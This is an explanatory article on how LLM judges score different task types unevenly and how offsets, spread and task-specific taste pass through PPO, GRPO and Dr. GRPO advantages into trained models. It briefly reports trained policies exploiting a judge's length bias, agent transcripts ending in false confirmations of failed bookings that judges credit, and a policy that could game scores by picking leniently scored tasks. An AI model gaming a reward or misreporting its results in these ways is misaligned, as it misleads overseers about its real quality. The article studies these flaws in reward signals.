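# How scoring biases between task types in LLM judges shape the models trained on their scores

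## From a judge's score to a change in the model

Developers train large language models in stages. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a set of prompts, something scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

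The scores used to train a language model often come from another language model, acting as a judge. In a single training run, a judge may have to score a poem, a piece of medical advice, a computer program and the record of a web search. An 8 out of 10 for the poem may not mean the same as an 8 out of 10 for the program. The judge may score poems more generously, be better at telling good programs from bad ones, or give extra marks for a friendly tone in one kind of task but not another. Such differences might make the trained model better at some tasks at the expense of others. Whether they do depends on how the training process turns scores into changes to the model's weights.

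Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. They write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy π answers prompt x with response y. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the response.

### Where the scores come from

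Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the response, either by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer or by running code against a set of tests. This program is called a verifier, and it usually returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that this approach works only where a verifiable right answer exists. A letter of condolence has no answer key, and neither does most medical advice, where a good reply has to be accurate, complete and readable by a worried person. For these tasks developers use a judge instead, which here means any model whose score serves as the reward.

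One common kind of judge is the reward model, a network trained specifically for scoring. People, or another AI system, look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model then learns to output a single number for each prompt and response, with the higher number going to the preferred response. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the standard loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) for one such comparison:

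loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and both responses answer the same prompt. If a reward model added five points to the score of every poem, its loss would stay the same. The loss therefore doesn't determine how high the scores for poems should be relative to the scores for programs.

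The other kind is the prompted LLM grader: a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions to grade. In the simplest version the instructions ask for a rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to lie between 0 and 1. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared this bare rating with grading against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria specific to one prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Its first criterion demands exactly five distinct artifacts, and later ones ask for things like engaging language. Gunjal and colleagues used 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. In one version the grader answers yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is

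reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

with a weight of 1.0 for an "essential" criterion and 0.3 for an "optional" one. Some schemes, such as the one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also give negative weights to things a response should avoid. A verifier is then just a rubric with a single criterion. In a second version the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. This second version did best, with a relative gain of up to 31% over the bare rating on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that comes with rubrics by physicians.

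A rubric narrows the judge's discretion without removing it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on the same medical prompts and rubrics under five different judges. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench. After training it scored anywhere from 0.296 to 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. No single judge came out ahead on every theme in the benchmark. (One of the five training judges also marked the final test, so the ranking deserves some caution.)

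### One prompt through a training step

The step begins with sampling, in which the current policy writes several responses to the same prompt. If the prompt asks for a short poem for a retiring nurse, the policy might write four different poems. Liu and colleagues sampled 8 responses per prompt, Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the GRPO algorithm described below, sampled 64.

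The judge then scores the four poems, say at 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Whether 0.6 is a good score depends on what the policy usually achieves on this prompt, so the algorithm converts each score into an advantage, which measures how far the score is above or below a baseline. If the baseline is the average of the four scores, 0.6, the advantages are +0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. The update makes the first poem more probable and the last two less probable, while the second poem contributes nothing to the update.

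The rule that turns advantages into weight changes is the policy gradient:

∇J = average over sampled responses of A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

J is the average score that the policy earns, and ∇J is the change in the weights that would raise it fastest. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which moving the weights makes response y more probable. The advantage A(x, y) determines how far to move them in that direction or, if it is negative, in the opposite direction.

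Lambert gives the full derivation, which is short. The average score is a sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its score. Only the probabilities depend on the weights. The change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, and substituting this turns the gradient into an average over responses that the policy writes, which a computer can estimate by sampling. The derivation has the raw score where the formula above has A. Subtracting a baseline from the score makes the estimate much less noisy, and the expected gradient stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the particular response.

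The judge affects this formula only through A, so everything it gets right or wrong about a response reaches the model through that one number. All tasks also share the same weights. A batch of training data mixes many prompts, and the pushes from the poem, the coding problem and all the others add up to a single push on those weights. The size of that combined push is the batch's gradient norm.

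### Three ways to compute an advantage

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is the oldest of the three algorithms that matter here. It gets its baseline from a second network, the value function, which is typically about as large as the policy. The value function reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the final score. In its simplest form the advantage at each token is

A = R − V(x, response so far)

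where R is the reward that the rest of the response actually brought in and V is the prediction. (Most implementations smooth this over several tokens.) The baseline here is something the system has to learn, from the policy's own responses, while the policy keeps changing. It can be wrong.

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, does away with the second network and lets the responses to one prompt serve as each other's baseline. For n responses with scores r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of response i is

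Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ) ) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores scatter around their mean. The four poems have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so their advantages become roughly +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Every token in a response receives the same advantage.

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") keeps the subtraction and drops the division:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)

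*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed removing the division by the standard deviation on the grounds that it distorts training. When nearly all the answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, their scores have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it gives that question extra weight. Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length, which softened the penalty on long wrong answers. Lambert sees a drawback in dropping the standard deviation, because a hard problem that the policy solves only once in many attempts then loses weight, and that problem may be the one worth learning from.

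Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the effect for right-or-wrong scores. If k of n answers to a prompt are correct, the scores have standard deviation √(k(n − k))/n. The push from that prompt is proportional to this number under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO. With eight answers, a prompt with one right answer exerts about 66% as much push as a prompt with four right under GRPO, and about 44% as much under Dr. GRPO. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, the prompt exerts no push under either rule. Bay and Yearick calculated that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight on a collection of some 215,000 maths problems. A judge that grades in fine steps will produce fewer exact ties than a verifier, so these figures apply only loosely to judged tasks.

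PPO and GRPO also limit how far one batch can move the probability of a response. The limit has no effect on the first update after fresh sampling, and the arguments about task types do not depend on it.

### The KL penalty

Left alone, the algorithm would chase the judge's score wherever it led. Many training runs therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The quantity to maximise becomes

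average score − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows quickly when the policy gives high probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

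What does the penalty buy? Lambert derives the best possible policy under this trade-off:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Take two responses to the same prompt, one of which scores 0.1 higher than the other. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by about 2.7. With β at 0.05 it multiplies them by about 7.4. The penalty thus keeps a preference in the scores from taking over completely, though even a small scoring error can shift the odds a good deal when β is low. (The formula assumes plain scores. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the exchange rate.)

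The usual reason for the penalty is that a reward model learns from responses that resemble the reference model's, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from that model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that a verifier doesn't have this problem, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Many recent runs with verifiers leave the penalty out, including the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model on mathematics with a rule-based verifier. Liu and colleagues, whose scores come from LLM judges, keep it.

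### Four parts of a score

Now suppose that one judge scores prompts of many task types, a task type being a category such as mathematics, coding, creative writing or web browsing. For a response y to a prompt x of task type t, one can write the judge's score as a sum of four parts:

r(x, y) = aₜ · q(x, y) + bₜ + hₜ(x, y) + ε

The first part is the true quality of the response, q, times the score spread, aₜ, which measures how far apart the judge scores good and bad responses in that task type. For example, a judge might give an excellent summary 9 and a mediocre one 5, but an excellent short story 7 and a mediocre one 6. If the difference in quality is the same in both pairs, the judge has a wider spread for summaries.

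The second part, bₜ, is the task offset, a fixed amount by which the judge scores all responses to a task type higher or lower than their quality warrants. For example, a judge might give competent poems about 8 and equally competent proofs about 6.

Task-specific taste, hₜ, is the part of the score that comes from a feature the judge over-rewards in only one task type. For example, a warm opening sentence might earn an extra point in a reply about a break-up but nothing in a reply about a software bug. The last part, ε, is noise, which is unpredictable variation such as the same essay getting 7 on one reading and 8 on the next. A judge has a scoring bias between task types when its spread, offset or taste differs from one type to another.

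The equation assumes a single scale of quality across all task types, and nobody has one that covers both sonnets and proofs. Any claim that a judge overrates poems relative to proofs must therefore rely on an outside standard, such as human ratings, and that standard may itself be biased. It is also easy to mistake a real difference in quality for an offset. A judge may give low marks in mathematics because the policy is bad at mathematics.

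Most published work on the failings of judges concerns biases other than those between task types. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) mention the familiar ones, which include position bias (the order of two responses affects which one wins), length bias and a preference for the judge's own writing. They also report some less familiar ones. When they reordered the score descriptions in the grading instructions, or replaced the numerals with letters or Roman numerals, GPT-4o's score changed on roughly 16 to 28% of responses, depending on the change and the benchmark. Each figure combines all of a benchmark's prompts, regardless of task type.

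A pooled bias like this can reach the policy. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, 97% of the trained model's answers hit a 4,000-character limit, against about 4% before training. GRPO's length division may have contributed, but they favour the explanation that judges reward length. Still, a length bias that is equally strong in every task type mainly suggests that answers will get longer everywhere. It gives no direct reason to expect the model to get better at creative writing and worse at code.

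The same bias can appear as either kind, depending on whether scores are pooled across tasks or split by task. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, define bias as a shift in the average score when only the surface of a response changes and its content stays the same. They tested for it separately on nine benchmarks. A note claiming that the answer had been carefully revised raised one small judge's scores by 0.41 points out of 10 on grade-school mathematics and by 1.15 on graduate-level science. Pooled scores would show this as an ordinary bias towards polish and hide how much its size depends on the task.

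The four parts of a score seem to affect training in very different ways. All three advantage formulas subtract a baseline, so the offset, which the judge adds to every response to a prompt, seems to cancel before it can affect the weights. Spread and taste change the gaps between responses to the same prompt, and advantages measure those gaps. By that reasoning, the offset matters least, though it is probably the first thing anyone would notice in a table of average scores. Some arguments accept this and locate the danger in spread or taste. According to another, a policy can drift towards the tasks its judge favours despite the subtraction. According to yet another, the tasks themselves cause the imbalance and the judge contributes little. These arguments disagree about which parts of a score reach the weights, and whether those parts make the model better at some task types at the expense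 of others.

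## How judges score different kinds of task

Much of the evidence on how LLM judges score different kinds of task comes from studies of other questions. Researchers use a language model to score the documents in an experiment, have people re-score a sample as a check, and publish the comparison in an appendix. The results cover office memos, school essays, chat replies and customer-service transcripts, though each study covers only a small part of what a modern training run contains. They still show that the judges' leniency, the spread of their scores and their accuracy vary by task, sometimes by a lot.

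### Leniency

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a workplace experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap. In one task, pairs of employees wrote a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. In the other, individuals wrote a response to three worries about AI at the company, including job losses. GPT-4o-mini graded every document on four criteria, with a maximum of 22 points for the plans and 20 for the responses. Trained people then graded a sample without seeing the model's scores, and 61 documents received a full set of human ratings.

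GPT-4o-mini scored both tasks higher than the human graders did, and the gap was larger for the responses. The plans averaged 13.8 points from the model and 9.6 from the graders, a gap of 4.2. The responses averaged 17.3 and 11.8, a gap of 5.5. The lowest possible total was 2 for a plan and 4 for a response, so the gaps come to about 21% and 34% of the available range. GPT-4o-mini's small size doesn't seem to explain its high scores, because the larger GPT-4o scored a sample of 176 documents only 0.34 points lower. The difference between the two gaps is less certain than the gaps themselves, because the sample is small, the two rubrics differ, and the human graders often disagreed with each other.

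Other judges are harsher than people. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then had twelve models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays on the 0–1000 scale of a Brazilian school exam. Eleven of the twelve marked below the human reference. The models' averages ranged from 30 points above it (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Severity also changed between versions of one model, with Sonnet 4.6 marking 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5.

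Eleven of these judges also marked four sets of 350 English school essays. Two trained people had already marked every essay. The table shows the average difference between judge and human scores, as a percentage of each set's score range.

| Judge | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 7 | Set 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −42.3 | −26.7 | −31.9 | −24.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −25.2 | −12.2 | −38.9 | −8.2 |
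| Qwen3-32B | −23.4 | −8.0 | −31.6 | −1.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −9.3 | −4.4 | −27.8 | −5.0 |
| Average of all eleven judges | −24.1 | −14.3 | −30.7 | −8.3 |

Qwen3-32B is almost exactly as strict as the human raters on set 8, but harsher by nearly a third of the scale on set 7. The two human raters differed from each other by about 1% of the scale on every set.

The jump in a judge's strictness between the two sets of school essays seems to depend more on the rubric and the score scale than on the topic. The Portuguese essays answer eight different prompts but share one rubric. Particular judges being harsh on particular prompts accounted for only 1.0% of the variance in their scores, against 16.7% for the judges' overall severity. Differences between prompts that all the judges shared added 3.5%, some of which probably reflects real differences between the essays. Each English set has its own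 marking guide and score range, although the English sets also differ in length and genre. The wording of the English rubric mattered too. When Sunkavalli paraphrased it, the judges' order from harshest to most lenient changed a good deal (a rank correlation of 0.56 between the two orders), whereas paraphrasing the Portuguese rubric left the order nearly intact (0.89). Offsets of this kind are likely in a training run that uses a different rubric for each task type.

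Judges can differ in leniency even when they share a detailed rubric. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 17 models work as agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) on 500 simulated support cases. Five judges read the same transcripts and applied the same six-part rubric. GPT-5.4 passed 33.8% of its cases when GPT-5.5 was the judge and 58.6% when Gemma 4 31B was, though all five judges ranked it first. Laskar and colleagues note that without human grades, nobody can tell which pass rate is more accurate. Their cases also all belong to one task type, so the study doesn't show whether any of the five judges is more lenient on support cases than on essays.

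### Score spread

When a generous judge gives most responses the top mark on a bounded scale, its scores no longer separate good responses from very good ones. In the Gap experiment, GPT-4o-mini gave 68% of the individual responses the full 20 points, while the human graders used a wider range of marks. A cap on the scale therefore links offset and spread, even though the four-part equation treats them as separate terms.

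*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) found the same crowding in a much larger sample. Twelve judges rated the chosen and rejected responses to 5,000 prompts from a preference dataset, scoring each response on its own. On a scale of 1 to 10, some judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the response that GPT-4 preferred strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so about 42% of pairs were tied. The same subtraction gives 69% for InternLM2.5 20B. Because these figures pool all the prompts, they show that narrow spread is common among prompted graders, but not which task types it affects most.

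Sunkavalli's essays allow a comparison between sets. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth, which looks like severe compression of the scale. Much of this could be an artifact of sorting by the human score. Some essays reach the top fifth partly because a human marker was generous, and any second marker, human or machine, will tend to score them lower. The English essays each have two independent human ratings, so Sunkavalli sorted them by the first rater's score and measured each judge against the second rater. All eleven judges still compressed the scale on sets 1 and 7. There was no compression on set 2, and on set 8, which consists of long narratives, the typical judge stretched the scale instead. The same judges can therefore have a narrow spread on one kind of essay and a wide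 one on another, and adding a constant to the scores can't correct that.

A more formal attempt to measure spread uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that tries to separate the quality of an item from the habits of the person rating it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven judges. They assume that each item has a hidden quality θ, and that a judge gives it a rating of at least k with probability

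P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here βₖ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of awarding k or more, and α measures how sharply the judge distinguishes quality near that threshold. Choi and colleagues compute the difference in median θ between items given the top rating and items given the bottom rating, then divide the judge's difference by the human raters' difference. A ratio of 1 means that the judge's top-rated and bottom-rated items are as far apart in estimated quality as the human raters' are.

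The seven judges had ratios between 1.03 and 1.48 for the coherence of general assistant replies. The ratios ran from 1.71 to 3.19 for the various qualities of casual conversation, and from 3.47 to 4.40 for the visual quality of images edited on request. GPT-4o's ratio was 1.16 for the complexity of assistant replies and 3.19 for the naturalness of conversation. Larger models were not consistently closer to 1 than smaller ones, and Choi and colleagues conclude that the ratio depends more on the task than on the judge's capacity.

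It is less clear what a ratio of 3 means for score spread. Choi and colleagues describe high ratios both as insensitivity and as an amplified perception of quality, which would have opposite effects on spread. By the formula, a judge with a high ratio needs a larger gap in quality to move from its lowest mark to its highest, which suggests a narrow spread. But the method infers each rater's quality scale from that rater's own scores, so the units may differ between raters. The conversation ratings also used a scale of two or three points, while the assistant ratings used five, and the coarser scale could account for part of the difference. The study is good evidence that judges' use of the scale, relative to people's, changes with the task, but weaker evidence about which tasks widen the spread of their scores and which narrow it.

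### Accuracy

A judge with an ordinary offset and spread may still put responses in the wrong order. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares scores from twelve graduate students and six language models on 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. It measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and falls towards 0 as their disagreement grows relative to the differences between items. The table shows the results on a 0–5 scale. The first column gives the agreement between the average human score and the average model score, and the other two show how reliable each group's average is, based on agreement within the group.

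| Task | People vs models | Among people | Among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.949 | 0.957 |
| Toxicity of a statement (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.930 | 0.573 |
| Truthfulness of answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.881 | 0.820 |
| Open-ended questions (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.899 | 0.632 |

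The models' scores track people's closely when the task is classifying a sentence, and much less closely when it is grading a summary or an open-ended answer, which is nearer to what a judge does in training. On open-ended questions, the average gap between human and model scores was 8.5% of the scale, smaller than the 10.2% for sentence similarity, so large errors don't explain the weaker tracking there. When most answers are of similar quality, a judge can score each one almost correctly and still fail to tell them apart, which is the ability that matters for training.

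Accuracy also varies among tasks that look alike. In the Gap experiment, GPT-4o-mini's ranking of the plans correlated with the human ranking at 0.79, but its ranking of the individual responses correlated at only 0.58, as one might expect with so many of them tied at the top. Sunkavalli compared the typical error of the best judge on each essay set with the typical difference between the two human raters. On set 8, the best judge's error was 2.63 points, slightly less than the human difference of 2.74. On set 7, its error was 3.54 points, nearly twice the human difference of 1.88.

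A judge's scores for agent tasks can sometimes be checked against a verifiable outcome. τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for shops and airlines, checks the final state of a database to see whether the agent completed the customer's request. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge of its own runs on this benchmark, without access to the database. With a generic rubric, the model passed 17.3% of the failed runs. With a rubric tuned automatically against known outcomes, it passed 11.5%, but the difference is only three runs, so the improvement is tentative. On WebShop, a simulated shopping website that scores how well the purchase matches the request, the same judge's scores under the generic rubric had a correlation of only 0.37 with the true outcome. A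 transcript can read well and end with a polite confirmation even though the booking never went through. A stronger judge would presumably catch more of these failures, and a judge that did not write the transcripts might be less likely to accept false confirmations.

There is less evidence on task-specific taste. In the Gap experiment, the correlation between a document's length and the model's score was 0.65 for the plans and 0.44 for the responses. This difference might mean that GPT-4o-mini rewards length more in plans, but longer plans may also have been better, and the crowding of response scores at 20 points would weaken any correlation with length. The test by Xu and colleagues is a much cleaner test for taste because it changes only the surface of a response.

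### Whether subjective tasks explain the gap

People disagree about whether a joke is funny, so no judge can agree with all of them, and a low correlation with their ratings may result more from their disagreement than from the judge. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) make this argument about their own grader, GPT-5, in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. GPT-5 scored three kinds of work that people had produced with a chatbot's help: an image meant to match a target picture, a message applying for a sales job, and a set of humorous acronyms. Three people independently rated 54 submissions of each kind.

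| Task | Judge vs average of three people | One person vs another |
|---|---|---|
| Matching an image | 0.575 | 0.387 |
| Job message | 0.171 | 0.280 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.156 | 0.226 |

Agreement between people does fall, which supports the argument, but it falls by about 42% from images to acronyms, while the judge's correlation falls by 73%. The two columns also measure different things, because the judge's scores were compared with the average of three people's scores, which is steadier than any one person's. If the three raters are interchangeable, a fourth person's scores should correlate with their average at about 0.50 on the images, 0.39 on the messages and 0.32 on the acronyms. GPT-5 did a little better than that on the images and less than half as well on the other two tasks. With 54 submissions per task, each of the judge's low correlations could be off by 0.25 in either direction,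 so this is only weak evidence.

The results of Li and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the objection. Their human raters agreed well on news summaries (0.930) and on open-ended questions (0.899), so these tasks were not too subjective for people to grade consistently. The models agreed with each other far less, at 0.573 and 0.632. An average over twelve people is steadier than one over six models, but with a correction for panel size, the figures for six people would still be about 0.87 and 0.82. Some of the disagreement among the models may come from a weak member of the panel, Mistral 7B, whose scores on open-ended questions shifted a good deal when the grading scale changed. The twelve human raters were graduate students, who may share tastes that a broader group wouldn't.

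Subjectivity also can't explain the failed bookings in τ-bench, where the database shows whether a booking succeeded. It seems that subjective tasks limit how accurate any judge can be, and that current judges often fall well short of that limit on those tasks. The training algorithm receives the same unreliable score whether the judge or the task is to blame, so the distinction matters less for training than for anyone hoping to fix the problem with a better judge.

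### Where the differences come from

For reward models, one cause lies in the training objective. The loss that Lambert gives, which looks only at the difference between two scores, comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise preferences:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Now add to every score a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

σ( [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

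A constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt cancels when two of those responses are compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, concludes that the comparisons cannot show whether a response is good in absolute terms, only whether it should score above another response to the same prompt. How a reward model scores poems relative to proofs therefore depends on factors other than the comparisons, such as the network's starting weights and how it generalises across prompts.

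Scores for different prompts lack a common scale because of how developers collect preferences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory restricts comparisons to responses that share a prompt. Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts, which would link the scales. The paper even argues that such labels would be more accurate, assuming scores follow a bell curve, because two responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality than two responses to the same prompt. It is unclear, though, whether an annotator can sensibly judge that a sonnet answers its prompt better than a proof answers its own.

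Spread is different, because the comparisons do pin it down. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula round gives the score gap that fits a given rate of agreement:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the share of annotators who prefer y₁. Suppose nine annotators in ten pick the better of two programs, and six in ten pick the better of two poems. A reward model that fits both perfectly will score the programs about 2.2 apart and the poems about 0.4 apart. A task type on which annotators split therefore gets a narrower spread. If they split because they honestly like different poems, the narrow spread is a fair summary of their views. If they split because they were tired or out of their depth, it is a bias.

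Uneven preference data can also affect scores through the same formula. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* notes, the share of correct labels depends on the annotators' ability and on how far apart the two responses are. A dataset might contain many casual conversations, which anyone can compare, and a few advanced proofs, which most annotators can't. The labels on the proofs would then be closer to random, and the reward model would have fewer of them to learn from. Scores for proofs would probably be noisier and less spread out as a result, although this is an inference from the formula, not a measurement.

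The numbers earlier in this section all come from prompted graders, which read an instruction and write down a score, so the lack of a common scale cannot explain them. The instruction and the rating scale partly explain them. When Choi and colleagues moved ratings of conversational naturalness from a three-point to a five-point scale, the share of variation that reflected real differences in quality rose from 0.57–0.87, depending on the judge, to 0.91–0.95. More detailed instructions made the judges less sensitive to small changes in wording but did little to help them tell responses apart. The best scale may also depend on the task. Li and colleagues found that moving from a 0–5 to a 0–10 scale lowered agreement with people on truthfulness from 0.565 to 0.404 but raised it on open-ended questions from 0.517 to 0.570.

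Missing reference answers are another likely cause. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the high marks for rejected responses to judges having nothing to compare them with, since most responses look strong in isolation. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation for weak agreement on summaries, truthfulness and open-ended questions. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, GPT-5 did best on the one task that came with a target to match. These comparisons involve different tasks, so they can't isolate the effect of a reference. But mathematics problems often come with a known answer, unlike requests for poems, and that difference alone could make a judge stricter about mathematics than about poetry.

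Finally, a judge may be bad at the task. Li and colleagues examined the items on which people and models disagreed most, and found that judging them typically depended on one specific element, such as a single factual claim. A model that missed that element had little else in the response to correct it. One mistake mattered less when the evidence for quality was spread over several parts of a response. Choi and colleagues found a more basic failure with images. For the coherence of summaries, the judges' estimates of quality rose steadily with the human scores, though the slopes differed. For the visual quality of one group of edited images, the estimates levelled off or fell as the human scores rose, and across the image tasks the correlation between individual human and model ratings was close to zero. Choi and colleagues suspect that the judges were measuring something other than what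 people meant by quality. If so, adjusting the offset or spread of the scores would not make them useful.

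## The case that a fixed preference between tasks cancels out

In Sunkavalli's experiment, Qwen3-32B marked one set of school essays almost exactly as people did, and marked another set lower than people did by nearly a third of the scale. Suppose a developer trained a model to write both kinds of essay, with those marks as the reward. There is a strong algebraic argument that the model wouldn't neglect the kind marked harshly, provided that the judge takes the same number of points off every response to a given prompt. The argument holds exactly for GRPO and Dr. GRPO, and on average for policy-gradient training with other baselines.

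### Why a constant drops out

Let the judge add a constant c to the score of every response to one prompt. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and a task offset is the case in which all prompts of one type share the same c. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean score for the prompt, so the advantage of response i becomes

(rᵢ + c) − mean(r₁ + c, …, rₙ + c) = rᵢ + c − mean(r₁, …, rₙ) − c = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)

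which is what it was before. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. Adding the same number to every score moves the scores together and leaves their scatter alone, so the divisor stays the same too. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, give this proof for GRPO, including the tiny number that real code adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

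Suppose a judge scores four responses to a prompt that asks for a program and four responses to a prompt that asks for a poem, and it adds two points to every program's score.

| Prompt | Scores | Score minus the prompt's own mean | Score minus the batch mean of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 8, 8, 9, 7 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 2, 0 |
| Poem | 6, 6, 7, 5 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 0, −2 |

The third column shows the Dr. GRPO advantages, which are the same for both prompts. GRPO turns them into 0, 0, 1.41 and −1.41, also for both prompts. The best poem gets as large an advantage as the best program, even though its score of 7 is the same as the worst program's.

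Since the advantages in every batch are the same with or without the offset, no later step that uses them can bring it back. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the same point about a bonus that two responses share. With two responses per prompt, the bonus cancels in GRPO's advantages, and it stays cancelled under clipping and repeated passes over a batch because those steps only use the advantages. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives the full objective that GRPO maximises and finds that its reward term does not depend on the absolute values of the rewards.

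Other algorithms have other baselines, and for them the argument is about averages. Each response that the policy samples contributes c · ∇ log π(y | x) to the update on account of the constant. Averaged over everything the policy might write for that prompt, the contribution is

Σ π(y | x) · c · ∇ log π(y | x) = c · Σ ∇π(y | x) = c · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = c · ∇1 = 0

where each sum runs over all possible responses. The last steps work because the probabilities always add up to one, whatever the weights are.

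Suppose the policy answers a prompt with a sonnet 80% of the time and a limerick 20% of the time, and a single weight controls the choice. With c = 1, every sampled sonnet pushes this weight by 0.2 towards sonnets, and every sampled limerick pushes it by 0.8 towards limericks. The likelier response gets the smaller push because its probability is already closer to 1. Over many samples the pushes cancel, because 80% of 0.2 equals 20% of 0.8. The same calculation applies to any baseline, good or bad, because the algorithm subtracts the same number whichever response it samples.

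The offset doesn't change the optimal policy either. In the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, adding c to r multiplies both exp(r/β) and the normalizer Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the factor cancels. Without a penalty, the constant raises every policy's average score by the same amount, so the same policy remains the best. This assumes that the developer picks the prompts, since a policy that could pick its own tasks could raise its score by choosing the type the judge scores generously.

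The argument also assumes that the bias is the same for every answer within a task type. On a scale that stops at 10, a judge that adds two points to the programs gives them 10, 10, 10 and 9, so the best program ties with two others.

### One baseline for the whole batch

GRPO needs several responses to each prompt to compute the prompt mean it subtracts. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts the mean of the entire batch, which typically holds a thousand or more responses, and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so a developer can sample only one response per prompt. *Part I* (2025) compares the two normalisation formulas, which differ only in which scores go into the mean and standard deviation.

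The last column of the table shows the advantages after subtracting a batch-wide mean from scores that include an offset. It leaves out the division, which would shrink all eight numbers equally. Every program now has an advantage of zero or more, and every poem has an advantage of zero or less. On average, this doesn't train the model to write better programs or worse poems. A higher advantage makes a sampled program more probable relative to other answers to the coding prompt. The probabilities of those answers must add up to one, so the increase takes no probability directly from poems. Over many samples, the extra pushes toward different programs also cancel out.

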